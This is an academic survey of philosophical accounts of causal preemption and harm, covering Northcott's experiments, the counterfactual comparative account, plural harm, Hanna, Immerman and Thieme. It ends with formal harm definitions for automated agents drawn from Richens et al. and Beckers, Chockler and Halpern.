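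In Soccer, the bad weather gives John the victory only because he is already far ahead, and his lead is also why he would have won without it. The weather would not have produced the result by itself, and neither would the clerk's moving the scheduled job to another server. The first meteorite, by contrast, would have shattered the window even if there had been no second one.

The war case also differs from the meteorite case in that Little attacks because Big is about to invade, whereas the meteorites fall together by coincidence. The backup cause is therefore part of the reason for the preempting attack, and people who refuse to blame the war on Little may be blaming it on Big instead.

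Collins had discussed an earlier version of Baseball Fielder. You catch a ball that is heading for a window, while a friend stands behind you ready to catch it if you miss. Most people would say you saved the window. If there is a brick wall behind you instead, they hesitate. Collins suggests that our judgment depends on how far-fetched it is to imagine the backup absent or failing. A friend can easily drop a ball, but a brick wall will almost certainly stop it, and gravity is even more reliable. This explanation would make the clerk a cause of the loss, because scheduled jobs sometimes crash.

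Hotel Coupon is the most persuasive of the four. Fred's coupon would have been enough for a free drink even if the receptionist had no others, and the backup was not why he returned it. But Northcott asked whether returning it *enabled* the drink, and his results suggest that this wording lowers agreement.

### Why Northcott calls the meteorite judgment an illusion

If the five cases do have the same structure, our judgments about them are inconsistent, and Northcott thinks we should reject some of them. We could reject either the judgment about Meteorites or the judgments about the other four. He concedes that his experiments are consistent with either choice. His reason for rejecting the judgment about Meteorites comes mainly from science.

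Scientists usually look for causes by changing one thing, keeping everything else the same and seeing whether the outcome changes. Controlled experiments do this directly, and many statistical methods try to approximate it. Northcott argues that these methods treat causation as making a difference, because scientists want to know what they could change by intervening. A definition that counts the first meteorite as a cause loses this connection to intervention, since stopping that rock would not have saved the window. He also objects that the alternatives are too complex. One recent definition, by Brad Weslake, takes three pages to state.

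Northcott then needs to explain why the judgment about Meteorites feels so secure. He suggests that we use a mental shortcut. A rock that hits a window usually makes the difference to whether the window breaks, so we call the rock the cause without checking for a backup. The shortcut fails in the rare cases where a backup exists. When a story emphasizes that the outcome was coming anyway, as Hotel Coupon does, we notice that the event made no difference and stop calling it a cause. Northcott compares the mistake to an optical illusion, which can persist even when we know it is one.

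Northcott adds that this argument helps only the but-for test. Preemption is a problem for that test in particular, so explaining away our judgments about preemption removes one of its main difficulties. Rival theories would still face their own counterexamples, and he knows of no similar reversals that would help them.

The appeal to science is weaker than it looks. We usually use experiments to find out whether a kind of event tends to make a difference, while preemption concerns what happened on one occasion. Northcott recognises the distinction but thinks one account should cover both. An engineer might learn from experiments that both corrosion and overloading can bring down a bridge, and then examine the wreckage of a particular bridge to find out which one did. If corrosion brought it down an hour before an overloaded lorry would have, she would report corrosion as the cause, and she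 would not be misunderstanding her experiments.

The four rejected causes also give the but-for test little support. The test implies that *every* cause makes a difference, so one real cause that makes none is enough to refute it, even if other events that make no difference are not causes. Northcott still has to show that the first meteorite did not shatter the window. The shortcut can explain the belief that it did as a mistake only if we already have reason to think the belief is false.

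### Cause, blame and difference

Northcott considers two vandals who throw bricks at a window. The first brick breaks it just before the second would have. He holds that the first brick did not cause the breakage, although he admits that it seems strange to deny that the first vandal is morally responsible. He replies that responsibility and causation often do not coincide. For example, we blame people for taking risks even when no harm results, and we take their intentions into account.

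The archive example shows that blame and causation are distinct. If a manager gives the clerk the wrong client's name and she deletes the archive in good faith, she destroyed it but may not be to blame. If a colleague scheduled the job out of spite, he is to blame for trying to destroy the archive, although his job deleted nothing. But this distinction doesn't rescue the but-for test. Even if the clerk and the colleague had the same bad intentions and took the same risk, we would still say that only the clerk destroyed the files. They would be equally to blame, so blame can't explain the difference.

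Producing a harm and making a difference to it are also separate matters. Hall argues that we have two concepts of causation, *production* and *dependence*. Suzy's throw produced the shattering, but the shattering did not depend on it. In *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, McDonnell draws a related distinction between a concept of causation that ignores what we find relevant and one that takes it into account, and argues that philosophers have confused the two.

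This offers another way to understand Northcott's results. The new guest got his drink with the coupon Fred returned, so Fred played a part in how he got it. But that part is hardly worth mentioning, because the receptionist had a stack of identical coupons. People who disagreed that Fred enabled the drink may have meant that his part didn't matter, while people who agreed about the meteorite may have meant that it was the rock that hit the window. Both answers could then be correct. Northcott did not ask separately about playing a part and mattering, so we can't tell from his ratings whether this is what people meant.

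Preemption therefore refutes the but-for test as a way to identify which act produced a harm, but not as a way to determine what difference an act made. Someone who wants to save the archive at 23:58 needs to know that stopping the clerk will gain only a minute unless they also cancel the job. The next morning, an investigator who wants to know who deleted the archive will have to read the log.

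## Preemption in philosophical accounts of harm

The log can show who deleted the archive, but not whether she harmed the client by deleting it. The philosopher Erik Carlson calls the *counterfactual comparative account* probably the most widely held account of harm. On this account, an event harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off had the event not occurred. By that test, she did not harm the client, who would have lost the archive anyway.

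### The but-for test inside the definition of harm

Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the account in terms of possible worlds. We take the closest world in which the event does not occur, and compare how well off the person is there with how well off they actually are. If W is the person's well-being, then:

harm = W without the event − W with the event

A positive result is a harm and a negative result is a benefit.

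This is the but-for test with well-being in place of a particular loss. There is no separate step at which we work out what caused what, so the test's trouble with preemption becomes part of the definition of harm. In each version of the archive example the client is at −100 with the clerk's command and at −100 without it. The harm is −100 − (−100), which is 0. (In the late version the client also loses one minute's use of the archive.)

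People accept the account despite this because it handles other cases well. It implies that death harms someone who would have lived on happily but not someone who would have lived on in misery, and it does so without supposing that the dead suffer.

The account concerns *overall* harm, which Hanna contrasts with *pro tanto* harm, or harm in some respect. Life-saving surgery harms the patient in one respect, because it is invasive, but benefits the patient overall.

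### Batman's heart attack and Bobby Knight's choking

Ben Bradley, who thinks moral theory would do better without the notion of harm, imagines Batman dropping dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a flaming cannonball that would have killed him hits his body. This is late preemption, since the cannonball arrives and fails to kill Batman only because he is already dead. The counterfactual comparative account implies that the heart attack did him almost no harm, since without it he would have lived only a millisecond longer, and that it benefited him if the cannonball would have hurt more.

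In a case from Alastair Norcross, a man called Bobby Knight loses his temper with a philosopher, Phil, and chokes him. Knight would have dismembered Phil if he had not applied what he learned in anger management classes. The dismemberment is the backup, and it never begins, just as the assassin's partner never fires.

Suppose that choking puts Phil's well-being at −5, that dismemberment would have put it at −50, and that it would have been 0 if Knight had left him alone. Without the choking, Phil would have been at −50, so the harm is −50 − (−5), which is −45. On the counterfactual comparative account, Knight has benefited Phil by 45.

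This result is worse than the one for the clerk, whose act counted as merely harmless. Bradley points out that a person could make his attacks beneficial just by becoming the sort of lunatic who would otherwise do something much worse. If Knight would otherwise have attacked Phil in a way that put him at −500, the same choking would have counted as a benefit of 495.

Knight's case also differs from the earlier examples of preemption. In Norcross's original telling, the choking partly crushes Phil's windpipe and permanently damages his voicebox. Those injuries would not have occurred without the choking, so it passes the simple but-for test for them. The wrong result appears only when we compare the injuries with a dismemberment that never took place. Fixing the account therefore requires a different comparison as well as a correct identification of what caused Phil's injuries.

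### What Knight could have done and what he would have done

David Boonin accepts that the choking does not harm Phil, and offers a comparison to make this easier to believe. Your parking meter has run out, and a police officer is about to write you a $25 ticket. To spare you the fine, he takes four quarters from your unlocked car and feeds the meter. You lose a dollar instead of $25, and Boonin thinks it plausible that the officer did not harm you. He says the same of Knight, if choking Phil really was the only thing that would stop Knight from tearing Phil's arms off.

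Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg reply that we can add a third option to both stories. The officer could have walked past your car, and Knight could have left Phil alone, although neither would have done so.

| What Knight does | Phil's well-being | Could Knight have done it? | Would he have done it if he had not choked Phil? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokes Phil | −5 | Yes, and he did | |
| Dismembers Phil | −50 | Yes | Yes |
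| Leaves Phil alone | 0 | Yes | No |

If we consider only the first two rows, the choking is a necessary evil, and Boonin's verdict is reasonable. Once we add the third row, it is very hard to accept that Knight did Phil no harm, and the officer who could have walked past seems to have done you a dollar's worth of harm. The counterfactual comparative account gives the same result with or without the third row, because it uses only the last column.

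Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, relies on the way these comparisons shift with context. Suppose somebody breaks your legs. If we compare this with a world where everybody leaves you alone, we will say that you would have been better off without the attack and that it harmed you. But if we are discussing a killer who was looking for you and would have spared you only if he found you injured, we will say that you would have been worse off without it. On Klocksiem's view, both claims can be true, each in its own context.

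This helps when nobody has said what would have happened instead, but Knight's case specifies it. Everyone who hears the case has the dismemberment in mind and still thinks that Knight harmed Phil, so a change of context can't produce that judgment. Johansson and Risberg add that the leg-breaker might also have been able to calm the killer down, in which case breaking your legs seems harmful even while we are thinking about the killer.

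Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, also doubts that what we morally ought to do could depend on conversational context. If harm depended on it, the clerk could make her deletion harmless by mentioning the scheduled job. Norcross holds a contextual view and accepts that it leaves harm with no fundamental role in ethics. *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025) defends the standard account against him and sums up his position as the view that no acts really harm.

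### Events that harm only together

Derek Parfit suggested in 1984 that several events can harm someone together, and Neil Feit developed the suggestion into a theory of *plural harm* in 2015. The simplest example is a tie, in which X and Y shoot Z at the same moment and either shot alone would have been fatal. Z would have lived only if neither had fired.

Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, set out a basic version of the theory. A group of events harms someone if and only if it meets two conditions:

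1. The person would have been better off if none of the events in the group had occurred.
2. No smaller group within it meets condition 1.

Condition 2 excludes irrelevant events. If a blackbird was singing during the shooting, Z would also have lived if neither the two shots nor the birdsong had occurred, but removing the shots alone is enough. Halpern's modified definition of causation has a similar condition and treats a tie the same way. A group may contain just one event, so whatever is harmful on the counterfactual comparative account is also harmful here.

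Batman's heart attack and the cannonball's hitting him form a group of this kind, because he would have lived if neither had happened. Strictly, though, the heart attack alone shortened his life by a millisecond, so it already forms a harmful group of one, and condition 2 excludes the pair. Feit's final version avoids this by measuring harm in degrees. The heart attack alone harms Batman to the degree of one lost millisecond, and the pair to the degree of all the life he lost.

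In Knight's case, the dismemberment never happened, so it cannot be grouped with the choking. Feit calls this the problem of *unavailable events*. He answers that something actual must make it true that Knight would have dismembered Phil, and he proposes certain of Knight's mental states, such as his feelings of rage. These states did occur, so Feit groups them with the choking.

Johansson and Risberg object that the rage does not guarantee the dismemberment, since Knight could have been just as angry with somebody who was an expert at escaping it. Their more damaging objection is that the choking drops out of the group however we describe the rage:

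- Suppose Knight would not have attacked Phil at all without the rage. Then taking away the rage is enough to leave Phil unhurt, and the choking is as superfluous as the birdsong.
- Suppose instead that the rage lay behind only the dismemberment, and that some other hostility made Knight want to hurt Phil in the first place. If we take away the rage and the choking, the hostility is still there, and Knight would probably have done something just as bad. If we add the hostility to the group, taking it away is enough by itself, and the choking is superfluous again.

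In the early version of the archive example, the job never ran, so its deletion of the files can't be one of the events that together harmed the client. But someone had actually scheduled the job. The archive would have survived only if neither the scheduling nor the clerk's command had happened, so Feit can say that the two together harmed the client. This works because the job and the command had separate origins, whereas Knight's actual attack and his possible one came from the same anger. Plural harm therefore handles late preemption easily, since the backup is an actual event, but it handles early preemption only when something that set up the backup can take its place.

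Feit also replies that it is acceptable to call the choking itself harmless. He compares it to torturing someone to prevent another person from torturing them more severely. But if the first torturer could have prevented all the torture, we would say that he harmed the victim, so the comparison works against Feit.

Plural harm also has a problem with late preemption, where it seemed most successful. Carlson and his co-authors imagine that X shoots Z dead and that Y then fires into the body. Y would have killed Z if X had not. The two shots form a harmful group, and Y's shot belongs to it as much as X's, although Y only shot a corpse. Most people want to say that X harmed Z and Y did not, but group membership does not distinguish them. Hanna uses plural harm to argue that the heart attack is at least pro tanto harmful because it belongs to a group of events that together deprived Batman of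 his future. By the same reasoning, the cannonball that hit him after he was dead also harmed him in some respect.

Some problems arise even without a backup. Suppose X and Y each inject Z with a substance that is harmless by itself, and the mixture kills him. The two injections clearly harm Z together. But Z would have lived without X's injection, and also without Y's, so each injection counts as a harmful group of one, and condition 2 excludes the pair.

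Feit's own theory also counts a group made up of harmful groups as harmful. Carlson and his co-authors show that this leads to a contradiction. Z has a headache that puts his well-being at −10 (the numbers are illustrative). One painkiller would bring him to 0. He takes two, which cure the headache but give him heartburn, leaving him at −2. If he had not taken one of the pills, he would still have taken the other, so each pill harmed him by 2. On Feit's theory, the two pills together therefore harmed him. But without both he would have been at −10, so together they also benefited him, and nothing can be both harmful and beneficial to the same person overall. The same example refutes the philosopher Magnus Jedenheim Edling's revised theory of plural harm.

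### Hanna's account of free acts

Hanna accepts the counterfactual comparative account's implication that the heart attack did not harm Batman overall. Batman would have no reason to care which of two equally painful deaths he died, so it makes sense to say that the heart attack harmed him only in some respect.

About Knight, Hanna thinks everything depends on self-control. If Knight is so overcome that choking Phil is the only way he can keep himself from dismembering him, the choking does benefit Phil. Hanna compares somebody who feels himself turning into the Hulk and roughly locks you in a basement so that he will not smash you. But if Knight acts freely, he could have refrained from hurting Phil at all, and Hanna thinks we should compare the choking with that. He therefore adds a separate principle for free acts:

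*A free act harms someone overall if and only if that person would have been better off in the closest world where the agent does not freely perform an act of that type.*

Acts are of the same type if the agent does them from the same *fundamental* intention. Knight chose choking as a way to restrain himself, but that intention does not explain why he attacked Phil or why he would otherwise have dismembered him. His intention to hurt Phil explains both, so it is the fundamental one. In the closest world where he does not act on it, Phil's well-being is at 0, so the choking harms him by 5.

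Johansson and Risberg respond by giving Knight two motives. He chokes Phil so that nobody ever speaks in such an annoying voice again. If he had not acted on that intention, he would have torn Phil's arms off to stop him from writing another boring paper. In the closest world without the actual intention, Phil is now at −50, so the choking again counts as a benefit of 45. Yet it seems absurd that whether Phil is harmed should depend on why Knight would have committed the other assault.

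Hanna discusses a similar case, in which Knight kicks Phil because that is the only way to keep himself from stealing Phil's savings. Hanna says that if Knight is in control of himself, his fundamental intention is to kick Phil *or* steal from him, and without that intention he would have done neither. The same answer would apply to the annoying voice and the boring paper. But we can construct an intention like this for any backup. We would then be choosing the intention because it gives the right verdict, when Hanna meant to derive the verdict from the intention.

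An act can also be harmless on Hanna's principle but harmful on the original account. Suppose the Joker shoots Batman to gain control of Gotham City. If he had not shot him, he would have tried to befriend him for the same purpose. But if he had not wanted control of the city, he would have shot Batman to keep up his reputation as a villain. The shooting is a harm on the original account because Batman would have been better off without it. It is harmless on Hanna's principle because Batman would still have been shot if the Joker had lacked his fundamental intention, which was to control the city. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, also argues that Hanna's defence fails.

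Even if the principle worked perfectly for Knight, it would not help with the clerk. Hanna says that there is no overall harm when one agent forestalls *another* agent's free act, the same verdict he gives on the heart attack.

A simpler repair would be to count an act as harmful whenever the agent could have done something better for the victim. Johansson and Risberg reject this because it makes almost every act harmful. You could give a stranger everything you own or travel across the world to become their servant, and on this view, whatever you do instead harms them. So their own reply about leaving Phil alone does not amount to a definition of harm.

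The dispute has a parallel in ethics. *Actualists* judge an act by holding fixed what else the agent would freely choose to do, and *possibilists* do not. Thieme (2025), in *Actualism and Joint Harm*, observes that the leading accounts of harm are actualist, argues that several objections to them arise for this reason, and defends a possibilist alternative. A possibilist still has to choose which of the agent's many options to compare the act with, and doing nothing is an obvious candidate.

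### Worse than nothing

On Immerman's account, you harm someone if and only if you leave them worse off than if you had done nothing at all. If Knight had done nothing, Phil would have been at 0, so choking him is a harm of 5. The account also avoids some false positives about harm. Suppose you cheer up a sad friend with a few kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal, which she would have enjoyed even more. On the counterfactual comparative account your kind words harmed her, but on Immerman's they did not, because they left her better off than if you had done nothing.

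The result changes when the backup is somebody else's. In one of Immerman's examples, two mafia organisations have each ordered the killing of a politician, Paul. You kill him, knowing that your rival Rivaille would have done so if you had not. Paul would still have died if you had done nothing, so you did not harm him. Immerman admits that this may look wrong at first, but compares it with pushing a pedestrian out of the path of one car and accidentally sending her under another. She would have died anyway, and it seems right to say that you neither harmed nor benefited her.

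That comparison is not entirely convincing, since you were trying to save the pedestrian. Immerman also suggests judging sets of actions. Suppose one murderer gives a witness a toxin that causes unconsciousness and later an agonising death, and a partner stabs the witness before the agony begins. The stabbing would have been more painful without the toxin, and the witness would have died in agony without the stabbing. So neither action left the witness worse off, given the other. But together they were harmful, because the witness would have lived if neither murderer had acted. This works because both murderers acted. Rivaille killed no one, so Paul's case has no second killing to put in the set, and Immerman's suggestion faces the problem of unavailable events that troubled Feit.

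Johansson and Risberg (2025), in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, attack Immerman's account with cases that contain no backup. Alexander kicks Brian very hard while singing him a nice song, and he would have kicked Brian even if he had not sung. If the kick is worth −10 to Brian and the song +4, Brian ends up at −6. He would have been at 0 if Alexander had done nothing. Because Brian is worse off than that, the song harmed him on Immerman's account. With a softer kick at −4 and a nicer song at +10, Brian ends up at +6, and the kick is harmless on his account.

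The obvious remedy is to consider each action separately and compare a world where Alexander only sings with one where he does nothing, but this gives the wrong result in some cases. Suppose a woman injects somebody with two chemicals that cause great pleasure together and great pain separately. The amended account implies that each injection harmed a person who felt only pleasure. Johansson and Risberg also consider comparing the song with a world where Alexander neither sings nor does anything *instead* of singing. This comparison fails if he is showing off that he can do two things at once and would have left Brian alone rather than do only one.

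Johansson and Risberg had earlier criticized Immerman's account with a case involving a backup attacker. Phil asks Knight the way to the library, and Knight chokes him. If Knight had not choked him, he would have given Phil the right directions. If Knight had done nothing at all, Phil would have walked into the wrong building, where Knight's equally aggressive brother Billy would have choked him. On Immerman's account, Knight did not harm Phil. Johansson and Risberg still find this example fairly persuasive, but they now concede that Immerman's verdict is defensible, because Phil was already on his way to being choked by Billy. They are therefore less confident that the victim was harmed when the backup attack would have come from someone else than when it would have come from the same attacker.

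### Choosing what to compare

Thieme, in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, thinks the original comparison is sound but that its defenders have applied it to the wrong acts. In Thieme's example, Jill envies Jack, a rising film star, and punches him, ruining his career. She could easily have left him alone, but if she had not punched him, she would have shot him dead. If we compare punching with not punching, the formula gives the implausible answer that she benefited him. If we compare *attacking* with not attacking, the same formula gives the sensible answer that she harmed him, because he would have been fine without an attack.

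The counterfactual comparative account assumes that we may evaluate any act by comparing it with its absence. Thieme calls this assumption *omnism* and proposes to drop it and evaluate only *relevant* alternatives. Which alternatives are relevant depends on the question the situation raises about what would be good for the person.

Thieme also applies this to choices people make for themselves. Arya has a painful disease and must take one of three drugs. Drug A would cure her, drug B would leave her with a life not worth living, and drug C would be worse still. B and C are blue. Arya likes blue and doesn't know what the drugs do, so she takes B. On the counterfactual comparative account, taking B benefited her, because she would otherwise have taken C. Yet she had every reason not to take B, because A was available. Carlson argues more generally that the account conflicts with the importance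 harm and benefit are supposed to have for our choices.

Fred Feldman similarly suggested in 1991 that some descriptions of a tragedy are more worth evaluating than others. Applied to Knight, this idea implies that attacking Phil was harmful but choking him was not. Immerman objects that the choking itself seems harmful. Thieme needs a principled way to say which description matters, and the appeal to questions is meant to provide one.

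Jill's backup was her own next act. The backup is also the agent's own act in Thieme's other main example, where Al Capone shoots a rival while stepping on a detonator that would have killed the rival anyway. "Killing" covers both shooting him and setting off the bomb, just as "attacking" covers both the punch and the shot. No description of what the clerk did covers the scheduled job, because the job was not something she did. If we compare her deleting the archive in any manner with her leaving it alone, the client loses the archive in both cases. Widening the description of one agent's act therefore solves Knight's case but not the clerk's.

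Thieme (2025) argues in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination* that harm depends partly on *grounding*, the relation between a fact and the more basic facts that make it hold. He concludes that no version of the counterfactual account answers every challenge from preemption.

### Causal accounts of harming

On a causal account of harm, the theory of causation determines how to treat backup causes. In *What it means for an event to harm*, Zhou (2024) defends a version on which an event harms someone pro tanto if and only if it causes them to be worse off than they were *before*.

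In cases of preemption, it matters that "worse off" means worse off than before. The client had an archive on Monday and has none on Tuesday, and Phil was unhurt before Knight choked him. The comparison doesn't depend on what Knight or the scheduled job would have done instead. If "worse off" meant worse off than one would otherwise have been, the client would not be worse off, so nothing could have caused them to be.

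Historical comparisons face a familiar objection. Suppose somebody has been in pain all her life and a thief steals the medicine that would have cured her. She is no worse off than before, so on this account the theft does not harm her unless it also takes something she already had.

Apart from assuming that simple counterfactual theories are false, Zhou takes no view on which theory of causation is correct and relies on common-sense judgments about what caused what. His account of harm therefore avoids disputes about causation, but it cannot settle cases where those judgments are uncertain, as they are about trumping.

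Johansson and Risberg's *A Simple Analysis of Harm* offers an even shorter definition: to harm someone is to influence their well-being negatively. They present it as a rival to both the counterfactual and the causal accounts. Carlson and his co-authors say that this idea explains why counterfactual accounts keep failing, since "negatively affecting" someone cannot be defined in purely counterfactual terms. The definition fits our judgments that Knight affected Phil for the worse and that the person who fired into a corpse affected nobody. But it fits them partly because it doesn't specify what counts as negatively affecting someone. If the clerk and a colleague disagree about which of two commands affected the client, they can't use the definition to settle the question.

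### The clerk under each account

The verdicts on the clerk, including every verdict on trumping, are derived from the definitions of the philosophers below, who did not apply their accounts to the archive case themselves. The verdicts ignore the minute of use that the client loses in the late version.

| Account | Knight's choking | Clerk, early version | Clerk, late version | Clerk, trumping version |
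|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual comparative | Benefit | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Plural harm | Benefit | Harm, together with the job's scheduling | Harm, together with the job | Harm, together with the job's command |
| Hanna's account of free acts | Harm | No overall harm | No overall harm | No overall harm |
| Worse than nothing | Harm | No harm | No harm | No harm |
| Causal, compared with the past | Harm | Harm | Harm | Harm, if her command was the cause |

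Hanna and Immerman propose revised comparisons that remove a backup belonging to the agent but leave any other backup in place. Whether the preemption is early, late or trumping makes no difference to their verdicts. Plural harm follows nearly the opposite pattern, since it requires a backup with a separate origin and fails when the backup is the agent's own temper.

In trumping cases, the clerk's command and the job's command form one group on the plural harm account, just as the commands of two clerks of equal rank would. The account therefore cannot accommodate Schaffer's judgment that only the higher-ranking command counts. A causal account can, but to justify the judgment we have to know how the system handled the two commands.

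### When there is no fact about what would have happened

Adam Wingårdh argues that there is usually no fact about what would have happened without the harmful event, though all these disputes assume that we know it. According to the LSE abstract of *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), in most standard cases of harm it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the event nor that he would not have been. If so, counterfactual accounts fail in ordinary cases as well as contrived ones.

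In *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, Peet and Pitcovski (2022) had raised a related worry based on physics. If physical processes are chancy in the way our best theories suggest, almost anything might have followed had an event not occurred. They argue that, on the standard approach to counterfactuals, this makes the value of any event for a person extremely indeterminate, ranging from terribly harmful to highly beneficial.

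Neither criticism resolves any pattern of preemption. In the archive example we stipulated that the job would have worked, so there is a definite answer about what would have happened without the clerk, and the account's wrong verdict follows from that answer. Wingårdh's complaint concerns cases where nothing is stipulated. If he is right, a defender who handled backups perfectly would still have to explain how the account applies to an ordinary punch.

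One response is to settle for probabilities. Hanna has some sympathy with the view that there is no truth about what a free agent would have done, but he suggests there may still be truths about what the agent would *probably* have done. The account would then imply that certain acts are probably harmful. That seems too weak for Phil, who was definitely injured, even if we don't know what Knight would have done instead.

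## Formal definitions of harm for automated agents

People can usually tell that Knight harmed Phil without having a definition of harm. A program that chooses drug doses or steers a car has no such judgment, so its designers need a definition that it can compute. Two papers proposed definitions that use structural equations. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) keeps the counterfactual comparative account but lets the user choose what to compare an act with. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) builds on Halpern's definition of causation, which lets us hold actual facts fixed.

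### Why outcomes alone are not enough

Richens and colleagues begin with a disease that kills half of the people who get no treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, but doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never kills anybody who would have lived without it. An algorithm that compares only survival rates would rate the two treatments equally.

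We could tell the algorithm to count a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1. That works until the facts change, for example if a new version of treatment 1 is the dangerous one. Richens and colleagues prove that this problem affects any objective that scores only the circumstances, the action and the outcome. If the user's welfare depends on the outcome, and the agent has at least two options besides the baseline, then some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the objective favour a needlessly harmful action. (An action is needlessly harmful if another would do at least as much good on average and less harm.) Retraining the agent after the change doesn't help, because the fault lies in the objective. The theorem assumes their definition of harm, so it can't show that the definition is right.

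They also imagine an AI assistant that manages Alice's $80 investment, which has an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. If it maximises expected return, it multiplies by 20 and exposes her to enormous losses. If it also penalises variance, it never makes the clever trade, however large the penalty. The trade doesn't change the variance, so a cautious assistant would rather shrink or cancel the investment. The penalty treats the market's fluctuations as if the assistant had caused them. An assistant with a strong enough penalty for *harm*, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the clever trade.

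Beckers and colleagues were more concerned with law. The European Commission's draft AI Act used "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, and the Commission reported that stakeholders wanted a definition. One of their examples involves preemption. A military drone misidentifies a refugee camp as a rebel camp and bombs it. Rebels camped nearby were about to kill all the refugees. The refugees would have died whatever the drone did, yet it seems to have harmed them.

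### Harm compared with a default action

On Richens and colleagues' basic definition, we measure the harm of an act against a *default action*, which the user of the definition supplies. The calculation has four steps:

1. Use what the agent did and what happened to update our beliefs about the background facts, such as whether this patient was allergic.
2. Replace the act with the default action, keep those background facts, and work out what would have happened.
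3. Subtract the actual utility from the utility in that imagined case. If the result is negative, count it as zero.
4. If the imagined case could have gone several ways, take the average, weighted by probability.

In symbols, with *a* for the act, *ā* for the default action, *y* for the actual outcome and *y\** for each outcome the default might have had:

harm = Σ P(*ā* would have led to *y\**, given *a* and *y*) × max(0, U(*ā*, *y\**) − U(*a*, *y*))

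Benefit is defined by the same formula as harm, with the subtraction reversed. Measuring the two separately stops one patient's gain from cancelling another's loss. With no treatment as the default, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because everybody who dies after taking it would have died without it. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of those would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. Its expected benefit is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for treatment 1. Subtracting harm from benefit gives 0.3 for both, so expected utility can't distinguish them.

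A harm-averse agent maximises U − λh, where h is the harm and λ is the weight the agent gives it. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so any positive λ favours treatment 1. When Richens and colleagues applied the method to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced the expected harm by 90% and the expected benefit to symptoms by only 2%.

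The default action replaces whatever the agent would otherwise have done. For Knight the obvious default is leaving Phil alone, so the choking is a harm of 5, as on Immerman's account. This approach also has the same weakness, because it doesn't remove a backup that belongs to somebody else. If the clerk's default is to leave the archive alone, the scheduled job still deletes it, and the harm is 0.

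### The golf-club robbery

To deal with other people's backups, Richens and colleagues add a *path-specific* version of their definition. Their example is a robbery. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and if she had not, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Let A be 1 if Alice robs Bob, E be 1 if Eve does, and G be 1 if Bob still has his clubs. Bob's utility is equal to G. The equations are:

E = 1 − A

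G = (1 − A) × (1 − E)

| Case | A | E | Bob's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice does not rob him | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alice does not rob him, and Eve is held at her actual value | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The basic definition compares the first two rows and finds a harm of 0. For the path-specific version, we choose which arrows in the model to count. Here we leave out the arrow from Alice to Eve, so we work out what Eve does as if Alice had still robbed Bob. Eve then stays at 0, Bob keeps his clubs, and the harm is 1 − 0 = 1. Only Alice's act gets a default. Eve's 0 is what she actually did, so keeping it is the same step as holding fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle.

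In these equations, Alice's decision stops Eve before she starts, so this is early preemption. Richens and colleagues also describe a model in which Alice's completed robbery stops Eve, as Suzy's hit stopped Billy's. Leaving out the arrow from Alice's robbery to Eve again shows that Alice harmed Bob.

The equations don't determine when to leave an arrow out, so the user must decide. In one story, Bob has $2, and Alice steals $1 from him before Eve can steal both. In another, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, too far away to stop her, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Richens and colleagues use the same equations for both stories, with utilities of 2 if nobody touches Bob, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve does. If the arrow from Alice's act to Eve's is left out, Alice's act has a harm of 2 − 1 = 1. If the arrow is included, the harm is 0. They want a harm of 1 for the theft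 and 0 for the shooting, since Alice fired precisely because of what Eve was going to do.

They conclude that "Did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer, because there is a *direct* harm and a *total* harm. That is reasonable for the shooting. But they choose total harm there because of Alice's motive, which is not in the model, so a machine with only the equations could not make that choice.

### Harm as causing a result below a default utility

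Beckers and colleagues use a default *utility* instead of a default action. They also put a full test of causation inside the definition. An act harms somebody if it meets two conditions, which they call H1 and H2:

- **H1.** The actual outcome has a lower utility for that person than the default utility.
- **H2.** For some alternative act, the actual act *rather than* the alternative caused the actual outcome *rather than* a better one.

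The causal claim in H2 applies Halpern's definition to one particular alternative act and one particular better outcome. A third condition, H3, defines *strict* harm by requiring that the alternative act, with nothing held fixed, would have turned out at least as well for the person as what actually happened.

They test the definition on Batman's heart attack, which kills him just before a cannonball would have. Let X be the heart attack, Y the cannonball's arrival, P his heart's stopping, B his being killed by the cannonball, and D his death:

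P = X

B = Y and not P

D = P or B

These are the equations for Suzy and Billy. Suppose being alive is worth 1, being dead 0, and the default is 1. Batman is dead, and 0 is less than 1, so H1 holds. If we remove the heart attack and hold B at its actual value of 0, P becomes 0 and so does D. The heart attack therefore caused him to be dead rather than alive, so H2 holds. H3 holds because the cannonball would have killed him without the heart attack, which is no worse than what happened. So the heart attack strictly harmed him.

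In a companion paper, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turned this into an amount. Let *u* be the actual utility, *u′* the utility of the better outcome in H2, and *d* the default. Then:

harm = max(0, min(*d*, *u′*) − *u*)

If several alternatives or outcomes qualify, we use the largest result. For Batman it is min(1, 1) − 0, which is 1.

The definition includes the minimum because the default utility may be unattainable. In the paper's example, Alice's restaurant bill is $100, the customary tip is $20, and the waiter's utility is the tip divided by 100. Alice has only $5 in cash and leaves $1. The highest utility she could have given the waiter was 0.05, so the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04. If she had been carrying $30 and still left $1, the harm would have been measured from the default of 0.2, giving 0.19.

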